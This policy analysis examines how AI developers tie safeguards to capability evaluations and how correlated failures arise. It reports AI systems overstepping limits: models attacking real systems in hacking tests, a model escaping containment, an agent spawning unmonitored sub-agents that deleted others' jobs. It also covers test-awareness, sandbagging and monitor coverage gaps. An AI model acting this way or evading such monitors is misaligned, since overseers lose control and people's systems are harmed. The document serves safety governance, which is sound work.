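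OpenAI restarted the large training run it had paused on August 28, after the new requirements were in place, and kept some smaller experiments on hold. It used both test results and safeguards to argue that Astra was safe enough to release. On difficult ExploitGym tasks with tempting targets nearby, Sol went after those targets in 56 percent of trials when it had no production safeguards, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but Astra often suspects that it is being tested, so its restraint might not carry over fully to real work. OpenAI sensibly added monitoring that can stop Astra's unauthorized actions after release.

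### Anthropic's missing classifiers

One of Anthropic's safeguards failed for eleven months even though the company's capability judgment was sound. Anthropic introduced its classifiers against biological weapons with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, but until April 2026 they didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

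A setting meant only for internal use had switched the blocking off. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access during this period and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models. The companies that supplied the contractors also vetted them, and Anthropic admits that many of these companies couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers its classifiers are meant to stop.

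The same setting switched off the logging of flagged conversations, which staff can use to find misusers whom the classifier failed to stop. One mistake therefore disabled both blocking and logging, two layers that look separate, and without the log staff couldn't easily notice that the blocking had stopped. This is a clear common-cause failure, but no evaluation result caused it.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the stored conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the others were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, chosen at random. They found a handful that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

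Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. That seems reasonable, although a Claude model chose almost everything that the human reviewers read. Anthropic also concluded that it probably has other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. Mowshowitz agrees that this is the right thing to worry about, and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect many conversations.

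In the worked example, suppose the evaluation finds the capability, but 1 percent of attempts arrive by a route where only the baseline stack is running. With the same leak rates as before, the average chance of success is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.125, or about 0.0022, which is more than double the strong stack's 0.001. An attacker who knew about the gap would use that route every time and succeed with probability 0.125, the same as if the evaluation had missed the capability.

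Anthropic's risk assessment and its safeguards both missed the contractor platforms. Its February 2026 risk report, published while the classifiers were still off, did not consider those platforms as a source of risk, so it missed a gap it might otherwise have exposed. Anthropic now says that the risk its models posed in February was low, rather than very low as it wrote at the time.

A second failure affected the same contractor platforms. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public, without the classifiers that block biological questions. Anthropic shut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Its evaluations had correctly led it to restrict the model, but neither the access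 limits nor the classifiers were working for anyone using this key.

ai.rud.is describes a smaller case from inside Anthropic. An employee whose AI use was neither logged nor monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions made that agent start others with their permission checks switched off, and these were unmonitored too. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, which is how people noticed. Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. A better estimate of the model's ability might have made somebody review those instructions sooner, but the immediate problem was that nobody had updated them.

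### Anthropic's hacking tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking evaluations. In a letter published by Casar's office, members of Congress asked whether Anthropic could confirm that there were no others. By September, Anthropic's count had risen to four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

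In these incidents, as in OpenAI's, the tests ran with reduced safeguards and the containment failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the incidents took place in environments run by outside organizations. Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of best practices.

A wrong estimate of the models' hacking ability is a less likely explanation at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A test environment meant to be offline needs to be offline however weak the model is, and Anthropic already knew that its Mythos models were strong hackers. But its policy has no threshold for hacking, as ai.rud.is points out, so a high score didn't automatically require stronger containment or closer monitoring.

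Anthropic also monitored only 0.2 percent of the category of traffic in which all the incidents occurred, according to ai.rud.is. If the monitor picks requests at random, it has only about an 18 percent chance of checking at least one of 100 harmful requests, and it must then recognize the problem. Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's confidence that it would notice serious misbehavior, because the company found these incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

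The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem in late July, although it had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models whose safeguards it had reduced. In ten runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The institute chose these models because they were capable, so a missed capability can't be the main explanation.

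### How well the cases fit the mechanism

The cases differ most in whether a better capability judgment would have helped:

| Case | Weak layers | Main cause | Likely effect of a better capability judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | Classifiers, containment, monitoring | Test design and an outdated view of the threat | Stronger containment and monitoring, but classifiers still off |
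| Astra before August 6 | Isolation and monitoring during internal work | OpenAI hadn't yet recognized the ability | Earlier protection |
| Anthropic's contractor platforms | Blocking and logging | One wrong setting | None |
| Anthropic's hacking tests | Classifiers, containment, monitoring | Test design and a configuration mistake | Perhaps closer monitoring |

The Hugging Face incident comes closest to this kind of correlated failure, but the mistake was mostly an informal judgment about the threat rather than a reassuring evaluation result. Astra is the best evidence that several protections can depend on a single rating, although that rating was correct. The contractor platforms show that layers can fail together even when the evaluation is right, so better evaluations alone would not make the remaining layers independent.

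None of these cases involved a dangerous model that an evaluation cleared, the company released with baseline safeguards, and somebody then used for harm. This is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. Even if developers had released 30 leading models with dangerous abilities and every such failure would have come to light, finding none would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 percent. In practice, some failures would stay hidden. The companies discovered most of the problems described here after a crash, an alert, a tip or another company's disclosure, and a person quietly using a model that everyone believes is harmless might cause none of these.

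## Whether a missed capability is found in time

A developer that misses a capability may still discover it later. Once a model is public, researchers study it and criminals experiment with it, and one of them may well get it to do something it seemed unable to do in testing. The developer can then strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. If this usually happens before anyone does great harm, a missed capability is a temporary problem, and it matters much less that it weakens several layers at once.

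AI Lab Watch severely criticizes OpenAI's framework but accepts a version of this argument. It considers misuse in biology and hacking relatively low-stakes when a company hosts the model itself, since the company can withdraw a model that people are clearly misusing. It expects that "probably small-scale misuse will happen and be noticed before large-scale misuse". This is plausible because most people who misuse a tool have modest aims. A model that could help with a mass attack would probably help with many lesser crimes first, and the victims would complain.

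### The length of exposure

The risk depends on how long the capability stays undiscovered. If successful misuses happen at random but at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one is

P = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The term exp(−rate × time) is the chance that none happens. At an illustrative rate of 0.02 successful misuses a month, or about one every four years, the formula gives:

| Time until the developer fixes the problem | Chance of at least one successful misuse |
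|---|---|
| 1 month | 2% |
| 3 months | 6% |
| 6 months | 11% |
| 12 months | 21% |

Quick discovery reduces the risk, but strong safeguards reduce it much more. In the earlier worked example, an attempt succeeded with probability 0.125 against the baseline stack and 0.001 against the strong one. A rate of 0.02 successes a month against the baseline would mean 0.16 attempts a month. Against the strong stack, the same rate of attempts would give a 0.1 percent chance of a success in six months. To get the risk that low with baseline safeguards, the developer would have to find and fix the problem within about a day and a half.

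AI Lab Watch's claim is about which kind of misuse comes first. Suppose small misuses are k times as common as large ones, and each has a chance q of revealing the capability, which the developer then fixes at once. The chance that a large misuse comes before the discovery is

P(large misuse first) = 1 / (1 + k × q)

Suppose there are 100 small misuses for every large one. The chance that a large misuse happens before the developer notices any small one is then about 2 percent if the developer notices half of the small ones, 9 percent if it notices a tenth, and 50 percent if it notices one in a hundred. Small misuses therefore give reliable early warning only if they are likely to be noticed as well as common. Staff are less likely to notice misuse of a capability that evaluations missed, because they have less reason to look for it.

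### Scheduled retesting

The most direct way to find a missed capability is to test again. Anthropic's original policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, using the extra time to improve its elicitation. It then lengthened the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't rush.

Better tests are worth some delay, but doubling the interval between tests slows discovery unless each test becomes at least twice as likely to find the capability. If tests are T months apart and each has a chance p of finding the capability, discovery takes T/p months on average. Tests every three months with a 50% chance of finding it take six months on average. Tests every six months would have to find it every time to do as well.

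Repeating a test also won't find an ability that the test systematically misses. In the earlier example, a shared flaw made every test miss the ability in 5 percent of cases, and in the rest each test missed it 30 percent of the time. A second test of the same kind would find about 60 percent of the abilities that the first one missed, but about 15 percent would still be missed however many times the developer repeated the test.

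Retesting is therefore most useful when the methods have improved. Version 2 of Anthropic's policy sensibly required a full new assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated, even if an earlier result was reassuring.

OpenAI says it may assess a model's risks throughout the model's life, including after release. When it approves a model, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold. For example, if it recorded that a model was safe only until someone gave it better laboratory software, staff could test the model again when that happened. This would help only if staff had foreseen the condition and were watching for it.

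### Periodic risk reports

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its public models. This schedule doesn't depend on test scores, so a model that the tests wrongly cleared is still reviewed again. The policy requires evaluation results for each model but doesn't require them to be new, and Anthropic expects to analyze similar models together. An old mistake could therefore carry over from one report to the next.

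A Risk Report can also be up to 30 days out of date when it appears. Mowshowitz writes that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year ago but now seems "like quite a while". If a model is released just after one report's cutoff, the next report could be almost seven months away. At a rate of 0.02 misuses a month, the chance of at least one misuse in that time is 13 percent.

Anthropic also publishes an analysis outside this schedule when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analyzed. For a model used only inside the company, it does so within 30 days of deciding the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both triggers depend on Anthropic's own estimate of the model, so they are least likely to work for a model it has underestimated.

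When a later review finds a greater ability, the company still has to act on it. The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the novel weapons threshold at models that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. In May, Anthropic narrowed this to models that can substitute for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, the August report says Anthropic's models may significantly help the relevant actors but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, the same finding could have counted as crossing the threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, and Anthropic restricted its strongest models' biology skills anyway.

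### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can catch systematic misses because they bring different methods and have less reason to defend the original result. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. This finding was valuable, but it concerned the report's argument and didn't reveal a hidden ability. It applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not to the more capable Mythos Preview.

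Anthropic's policy now requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic wrongly placed a model below that threshold, the mistake would remove the requirement for the review that might have caught it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review even when none is required, but it didn't for the August report.

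The rules for these reviews are otherwise good. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, must know how evaluations can mislead, and see a nearly unredacted report. However, the policy gives them the report rather than the model, so they could notice a saturated test or a badly worded survey but would have trouble finding an ability that nobody had elicited.

People without that access depend on what the company publishes. When Anthropic had Claude review a draft of the August report's misalignment section, Claude objected that the company had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' behavior. Claude thought Anthropic could have described the incident in general terms instead. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

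### Bug bounties

Bug bounties attract many inventive people, but the sponsor decides what they look for. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared it with bounties it ran from April to September 2026. The company had aimed for its own methods to match or exceed the participants' combined findings, and announced in October that it had met this goal early. This is progress in testing safeguards, but the bounties targeted classifiers against biological weapons, so they mainly revealed ways around protection from a threat Anthropic already knew about. If an evaluation misses a capability and the model therefore stays at ASL-2, it has no such classifiers for participants to test.

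### Usage monitoring

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the best public evidence of what a developer notices after release. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop weapons. Anthropic emphasizes that the people involved were working scientists and doesn't claim that they intended harm.

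One case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked all the related exchanges, but staff investigated anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The blocked request exposed a much larger problem, but it was caught by a classifier built for a danger that Anthropic had already recognized.

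Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which have weaker safeguards. Anthropic read the exchanges and judged that the models had given limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design, as one would have predicted from the models' evaluations. If the evaluations had missed a serious biological ability in either model, the researcher would have had access to it for those weeks.

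In two cases involving toxins, the classifier let most of the work through because Anthropic built it to keep novices from making known weapons, and the researchers were studying novel compounds. Anthropic banned the researchers' accounts for using Claude from unsupported countries. Location rules and customer identity checks don't depend on how a model scored on its tests. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

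To recognize a missed capability, someone has to notice a suspicious user, and an expert has to read the stored conversation and judge whether the model's answers were better than its evaluations indicated. Anthropic kept no conversations from the service that the chikungunya platform used.

Misuse may also be over before anyone reviews it. In another of the five cases, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers didn't block it because the proposal aimed to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus.

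### Reports from users and staff

Of the ways to find a missed capability, reports depend least on the original evaluation, because a person can report a dangerous answer without knowing how the model scored on its tests. Anthropic accepts reports by email and through a disclosure form, and OpenAI also counts employees, regulators and the press among its sources of warnings. But somebody must have a reason to report. Honest users rarely ask for help with a weapon, and somebody who asked for it and got it would keep quiet.

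### Capabilities that people recognized after release

People have found new abilities in models that were already in use. GPT-3 improved when it wrote out its reasoning, and GPT-4 Turbo improved when it had better hacking tools. Researchers made both discoveries by trying a new method, without a harmful incident to alert them.

There seems to be no public case in which a company's evaluation found that a model did not pose a severe danger and later use proved that finding wrong. This is mildly reassuring, but the public record is very limited. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of possible biological weapons misuse on its own platform before the September report.

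Safeguard failures show how slow discovery can be. Anthropic's biological classifiers were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and the company admits that a threat actor could probably have gained access during that time by getting a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Assuming six months in the earlier example therefore isn't especially pessimistic. At 0.02 successful misuses a month, a capability missed for eleven months would carry a 20 percent chance of at least one successful misuse.

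### Where later correction is enough

Later correction works best when the harms are visible, repeated and at least partly reversible, and when the developer hosts the model. Extortion can meet these conditions. Anthropic found suspected affiliates of the crime group ShinyHunters using Claude to steal companies' data and demand payment. Victims learn of the theft from the demand, and each case gives the developer another chance to learn what its model can do. The early victims are still harmed, and in one breach the thieves went from first access to bulk data theft within hours, but a developer that learns from those cases can prevent many more.

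But repeated harms aren't always visible. Anthropic also describes a group, apparently linked to Russian state espionage, that took over people's WhatsApp accounts and suppressed read receipts so the owners wouldn't notice it copying their conversations. Spies have strong reason to keep a useful capability secret, so even frequent misuse might not reveal it.

The argument is weakest when one success would be a catastrophe, since the catastrophe might be the first unmistakable sign of the capability. AI Lab Watch recognizes this limit in a footnote about OpenAI's framework, which lets the company cite the number of jailbreaks found in past deployments as evidence that its safeguards work. AI Lab Watch thinks this makes sense if the danger comes from a hundred teams misusing a model, but not if misuse by even one team would be too much. The developer might notice an amateur's long project in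 time, but would be much less likely to notice a skilled team that needed only a few answers.

A developer also needs control over the model to respond to a missed capability. The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban and began sending biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic could still have added safeguards to Claude or withdrawn it. It could do neither for copies running on stolen or openly released weights, so people could keep misusing the model after the capability was discovered. Even an average of 0.02 successful misuses a month would give a 70 percent chance of at least one over five years, and the rate would probably be higher without the developer's safeguards.

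## Making safeguards less dependent on evaluation results

Finding out later that an evaluation was wrong helps least when a single misuse would be a catastrophe. For those dangers, a developer needs safeguards that are adequate even before it finds the error.

The formula for the gated stack, P(harm) = (1 − m) × S + m × W, shows where a developer can intervene. It can lower W, the chance that an attempt gets through the baseline stack, or m, the chance that a dangerous model ends up with only that stack. It can also lower S, the chance that an attempt gets through the strong stack. In the worked example, the evaluation missed 10 percent of dangerous models, and each of three layers let through 0.1 of attempts when strong and 0.5 at baseline. Several changes to that example compare as follows:

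| Change | Chance of harm, 1 attempt | Chance of harm, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0134 | 0.186 |
| Halve the leak of each strong layer | 0.0126 | 0.111 |
| Halve the miss rate | 0.0072 | 0.140 |
| Cut each baseline leak from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.0036 | 0.179 |
| Add a trigger that catches 80% of missed models | 0.0035 | 0.113 |
| Run one of the three strong layers on every model | 0.0034 | 0.178 |
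| Run all three strong layers on every model | 0.0010 | 0.095 |

Improving the strong layers barely reduces the risk from a single attempt, because most of that risk comes from models that never get those layers. Modest improvements to the baseline safeguards cut the risk by nearly three quarters.

With 100 attempts, the same baseline improvements hardly matter, because a persistent attacker gets past a slightly better baseline anyway. Improving the strong layers or moving missed models onto them helps more. Limiting attackers to ten attempts on every model would help most, reducing the risk from 0.186 to 0.083. The table omits the costs of these changes, which differ greatly.

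### Stronger baseline safeguards

The most direct remedy is to give every model more protection, whatever its tests show. Refusal training is a good candidate because, once done, it adds little to the cost of each answer. OpenAI reported in September that Astra refused 91.5 percent of hacking requests in the company's jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results correspond to leaks of about 0.09 and 0.41, which happen to be close to the invented 0.1 and 0.5 in the worked example. An attacker who adapts would get past refusals more often than a fixed set of tests does, and the same training may work less well on small models. Still, OpenAI made this improvement for a model it already knew to be a strong hacker, and it could try the same methods on models that look harmless.

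Some safeguards depend on the user more than the model. With Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of hacking requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and it considers more context when monitoring those users. A developer could apply this kind of rule to all its models, since an account can be suspicious whichever model it uses. It could also close accounts that keep trying to get past refusals, which would limit the number of attempts.

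Inside the company, the equivalent is a more secure research environment. Since the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are access rights that stay active when nobody needs them. It has also designed its network controls so that one compromised workload can't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. These changes protect against any model running in that environment, including one whose hacking ability nobody has noticed. OpenAI still reserves its strictest security for Astra and hacking-related work, and says meeting the new standards has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

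### Acting when a capability can't be ruled out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping amateurs make biological weapons, though it hadn't established this. The results of its weapons-planning trial were worrying but inconclusive. A company that waited for proof could have released the same model with ASL-2 safeguards and continued testing.

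Acting on doubt reduces the number of dangerous models that stay on the baseline. Suppose that, in the worked example, half of the dangerous models the evaluation misses produce an inconclusive result and the other half look harmless. Treating every inconclusive result as positive would then halve the miss rate and lower the chance of harm from one attempt from 0.0134 to 0.0072. It would not catch the models that look harmless, such as those that sandbag well or that testers never gave the right tools.

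Anthropic made the precaution more useful by extending it to every model at least as capable as Opus 4. Doubt about one model is then enough reason to keep the safeguards on later ones, even if their biology tests look reassuring. The classifiers covered a fairly narrow set of weapons questions, which limited the disruption to ordinary users. But they were missing from the contractor platforms, so deciding to switch on a safeguard doesn't guarantee that it runs everywhere.

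The rule becomes harder to follow as models approach a threshold, because developers then have doubts about almost every capable model. Anthropic reached this point with automated AI research shortly before it replaced the policy in February 2026. A developer that must act on any doubt also has a reason to write tests that remove doubt. Outside review of how the developer ruled out a capability would help with this problem.

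### Margins below the threshold

A developer can also strengthen safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to allow this. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* offers a template for developers whose models aren't yet among the most capable. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. A general capability threshold and a set of "pre-hazard" thresholds come before the thresholds for hazardous capabilities.

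The margin needed depends on how far a test can underestimate a model. Suppose a model's true score is 85 and the dangerous level is 80. Suppose also that poor elicitation lowers scores by 10 points on average, and that the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, so large ones are rarer than small ones. With an alert at 80, which leaves no margin, the test misses this model whenever the shortfall exceeds 5 points, which happens 61 percent of the time. An alert at 60 would reduce the misses to 8 percent, and an alert at 40 to about 1 percent.

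Margins help much less against systematic misses. If there is also a 5 percent chance that testers lack a vital tool and a dangerous model scores close to zero, an alert at 60 misses the model 13 percent of the time and an alert at 40 still misses it 6 percent of the time. Lowering the alert further would mainly catch harmless models. Test scores can also fall far below what a model can do. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow flaws rose by 95 percentage points when researchers gave it better tools and several attempts.

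With a margin, developers apply strong protection to models that don't yet need it. They also have to justify the margin's size, which Anthropic found hard to do for its original sixfold buffer. A wide margin based on a rough guess is probably still better than a narrow one that assumes the tests are accurate.

### Triggers that need no dangerous-capability test

A developer can use something other than dangerous-capability tests to trigger safeguards, such as the amount of compute used in training. The developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, and neither weak elicitation nor sandbagging can change that amount. OpenAI notes that its Frontier Governance Framework, unlike its Preparedness Framework, depends on compute thresholds set by law. But these laws mostly require developers to write and follow a framework, and the frameworks tie many safeguards to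 evaluation results. Compute thresholds would reduce that dependence only if they triggered the safeguards directly.

Compute is also a crude measure. A small model trained to imitate a large one can gain much of its ability with far less computing power, while some large models will be harmless in the areas that matter. A compute trigger is therefore better as an extra reason to add safeguards than as the only one.

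General ability is more informative, and OpenAI already uses it to decide which training and evaluations to monitor. Under its rule for models at least as capable as Sol, small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it produces each token, a short piece of text. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning.

The Hugging Face incident is a good argument for this rule. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the escaped model wasn't monitored because the company had underestimated what it could do. That model was about as large as Sol, so a rule based on general ability would probably have covered it.

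Developers measure general ability with many ordinary tests, so one faulty test matters less. A model that sandbagged on all of them would look like a poor product, and its developer might never release it. The rule is weakest for a small model with one unusual skill, as in the earlier biological weapons example. Its general scores would be low, and the biology test would have missed the skill.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, proposes shared standards under which developers must show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass successive capability thresholds. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, alongside other tests, to judge when a model has reached one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

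perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each correct next token)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Measuring perplexity requires no list of dangers, expert graders or elicitation in the usual sense. However, better software around a model can make it more dangerous without changing its perplexity. Giving GPT-4 Turbo better hacking tools did not change the model itself, so its perplexity on the same text would have stayed the same.

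*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal specifies neither the first cutoff nor the evidence a developer would need to pass the first check, which covers how well people can monitor a model. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for an opening proposal, but without a numerical cutoff nobody can tell which models it would hold back. OpenAI makes a strong case for sharing the standard, arguing that a developer that slows down alone can lose ground to competitors.

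Incidents can also trigger safeguards. After failures in internal use, for example, OpenAI began monitoring whole sequences of its long-running model's actions. Such triggers respond to what a model actually did, so they can work even when every test was wrong. However, something has to go wrong first, so they are most useful when they respond to small failures.

OpenAI's new alert procedure makes its safeguards less dependent on evaluation results. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this procedure, tracing the June 27 alert to ExploitGym wouldn't have been enough reason to let the run continue.

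### Separate teams and outside evaluators

If the same people write the tests, design the safeguards and judge both, one misunderstanding can weaken all three. OpenAI has separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, but its Safety Advisory Group reviews both. This helps the group weigh the risk as a whole, but its two reviews aren't independent of each other.

It would help to have separate teams list threats for the capability evaluations and for the safeguards. If each team made its own list before comparing them, one might include a danger the other forgot. There are few experts in biological weapons, though, and paying two teams to do similar work could leave each too small. Complete separation would also stop the safeguards team from learning what evaluators had found. Having the teams work separately at first and then share their results seems a reasonable compromise.

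Outside evaluators who use their own methods can catch dangerous models that a company's evaluation misses. In the worked example, suppose an outside group tested every model and independently missed 30 percent of the dangerous ones. Then 3 percent of dangerous models would get past both evaluations, and the chance of harm from one attempt would fall to about 0.0047. If the group reused the company's tests and tools, it might find nothing new. The benefit also depends on testing models that the company has cleared. Where outside testing is too expensive for every model, a developer should choose some of the cleared ones at random, because choosing by score would again rely on evaluation results that may be wrong.

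Governments could pay for part of this. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and support independent assessments. A public institute has less commercial reason to want a model released, and it can compare models from several companies. But it needs access to unreleased models, often with reduced safeguards, and that access creates its own risk, as the UK AI Security Institute found in July. Limited time can also constrain its evaluations, as it did in Apollo Research's three-day test of Astra.

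### Testing safeguards as if the capability existed

Testers can measure a safeguard without knowing whether the model behind it is dangerous, by assuming that it is and testing whether an attacker would get through. For a model that seems unable to help with weapons, they could pick a harmless subject that the model knows well, train the refusals and classifiers to treat it as forbidden, and pay people to try to extract the answers. This would estimate W, which developers otherwise have little reason to measure because they believe nothing dangerous lies behind the baseline.

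OpenAI has applied a similar idea to containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company strengthened the isolation of its research systems and then had its strongest models attack them. The attacks revealed escapes from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These are close to the weaknesses that agents exploited before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found them by attacking the environment directly, without first having to assess the danger of each model the environment might hold.

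This kind of test can only be as strong as the best models and people available to attack the environment. An environment that withstands today's models may not contain the next one, so OpenAI would have to repeat the test as its models improve. The tests also require computing power and skilled staff, and the attacking agents themselves need strong containment.

The method doesn't change the safeguards unless the developer acts on the results. If testers report that the baseline stack lets through one attempt in eight, a developer may still decide that the model is harmless and leave the baseline unchanged. But that decision would be explicit and would show how much the developer was relying on the evaluation.

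### Safety cases that list shared assumptions

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough. For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes arguments that rely on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities, which may be enough for current systems, from arguments that rely on safeguards, which more dangerous systems would need. An argument based only on lack of capability fails if the capability evaluation was wrong.

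A safety case would be more useful here if it listed every assumption, which layers depended on it, and what would remain if it were false. For the small model that could secretly help with a biological weapon, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | What depends on it | What remains if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't help an amateur make a known weapon | Leaving off classifiers and vetting, and giving low priority to monitoring and jailbreak reports | Refusal training, account bans, DNA screening |
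| The model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing | The check for sandbagging, and much of the monitoring after release | Monitoring of the model's actions |
| The list of threats is complete | Evaluations, classifiers, red-teaming | Weight security, general access limits |

The first row shows that one mistaken belief would weaken four protections. The developer could make at least one of them independent of that belief, for example by running classifiers on every model.

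OpenAI treats safety cases for training as an "aspirational north star", and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Safety cases will take a lot of expert time, and they can give false comfort if a company writes them to justify a decision it has already made. They also can't include assumptions that nobody has noticed. Even so, a plain list like the one above would take little effort, and developers could start writing one before anyone settles what a full safety case requires.

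### The case for keeping some safeguards gated

Developers tie strong safeguards to evaluation results only because those safeguards take resources. OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, though the figure varies between workloads. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, an OpenAI spokesperson connected the figure to internal research. Monitoring customers' use may take more or less computing power.

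Strong safeguards also block useful work. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its checks might interrupt tasks that don't appear related to hacking, especially for long-running agents. People using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but API customers' tasks stop. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, so many defenders had to wait for a tool that might have helped them find flaws before attackers did.

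Research slows down too. OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work when it moved paused Astra workloads to more secure environments, so some of that work had also been paused. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause after Hugging Face and the extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Imposing the same requirements on every small model would cause many more delays, and staff would have to investigate many more false alarms, leaving them less time for important alerts.

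A break-even calculation helps show when it is worthwhile to apply safeguards regardless of test results. Suppose 5 percent of new models have a dangerous capability, and the tests miss 10 percent of those and never flag a harmless model. Of 1,000 models, 955 would pass, including all 950 harmless models and 5 of the 50 dangerous ones. A model that passes therefore has a 5 in 955 chance of being dangerous, or about 0.5 percent.

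If that model is dangerous, giving it the full strong stack lowers the chance that one misuse attempt succeeds from 0.125 to 0.001. The expected benefit is 0.00524 × 0.124, or about 0.065 percent of the harm at stake, so the full stack is worthwhile if it costs less than that. For harm of $200 billion, which is within OpenAI's definition of severe harm, the limit is about $130 million for each model.

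On a model that costs $500 million a year to run, monitoring at 20 percent would cost $100 million a year, before counting the other safeguards or the legitimate work they block. The full stack could easily cost more than it is worth for such a model. But the answer changes a lot with the inputs:

- With ten attempts instead of one, the break-even cost rises to about 0.38 percent of the harm.
- If the tests miss half of the dangerous models, it rises to about 0.32 percent, still for one attempt.
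- If only one model in 1,000 has the capability, it falls to about 0.001 percent.
- If there is only a one-in-ten chance that anyone makes the attempt, it falls by a factor of ten.

A developer can add strong layers to the baseline one at a time. With the original inputs, the first strong layer on a clean model is worth up to 0.052 percent of the harm, because it lowers an attack's chance of success from 0.125 to 0.025. A second adds up to 0.010 percent and a third up to 0.002 percent. For $200 billion of harm, those shares are about $105 million, $21 million and $4 million. This favors running one cheap strong layer on every capable model and using the more expensive ones only when evaluation results call for them, at least when attackers get few attempts.

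The same reasoning supports using the full stack when evaluation results are inconclusive. Suppose that 3 of the 5 missed models, along with 97 harmless ones, gave inconclusive results. A model from this group of 100 has a 3 percent chance of being dangerous, so the full stack is worth up to 0.37 percent of the harm. For the 855 models that still look harmless, it is worth only about 0.03 percent. Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 therefore applied safeguards where they were likely to do more good than on a randomly chosen model.

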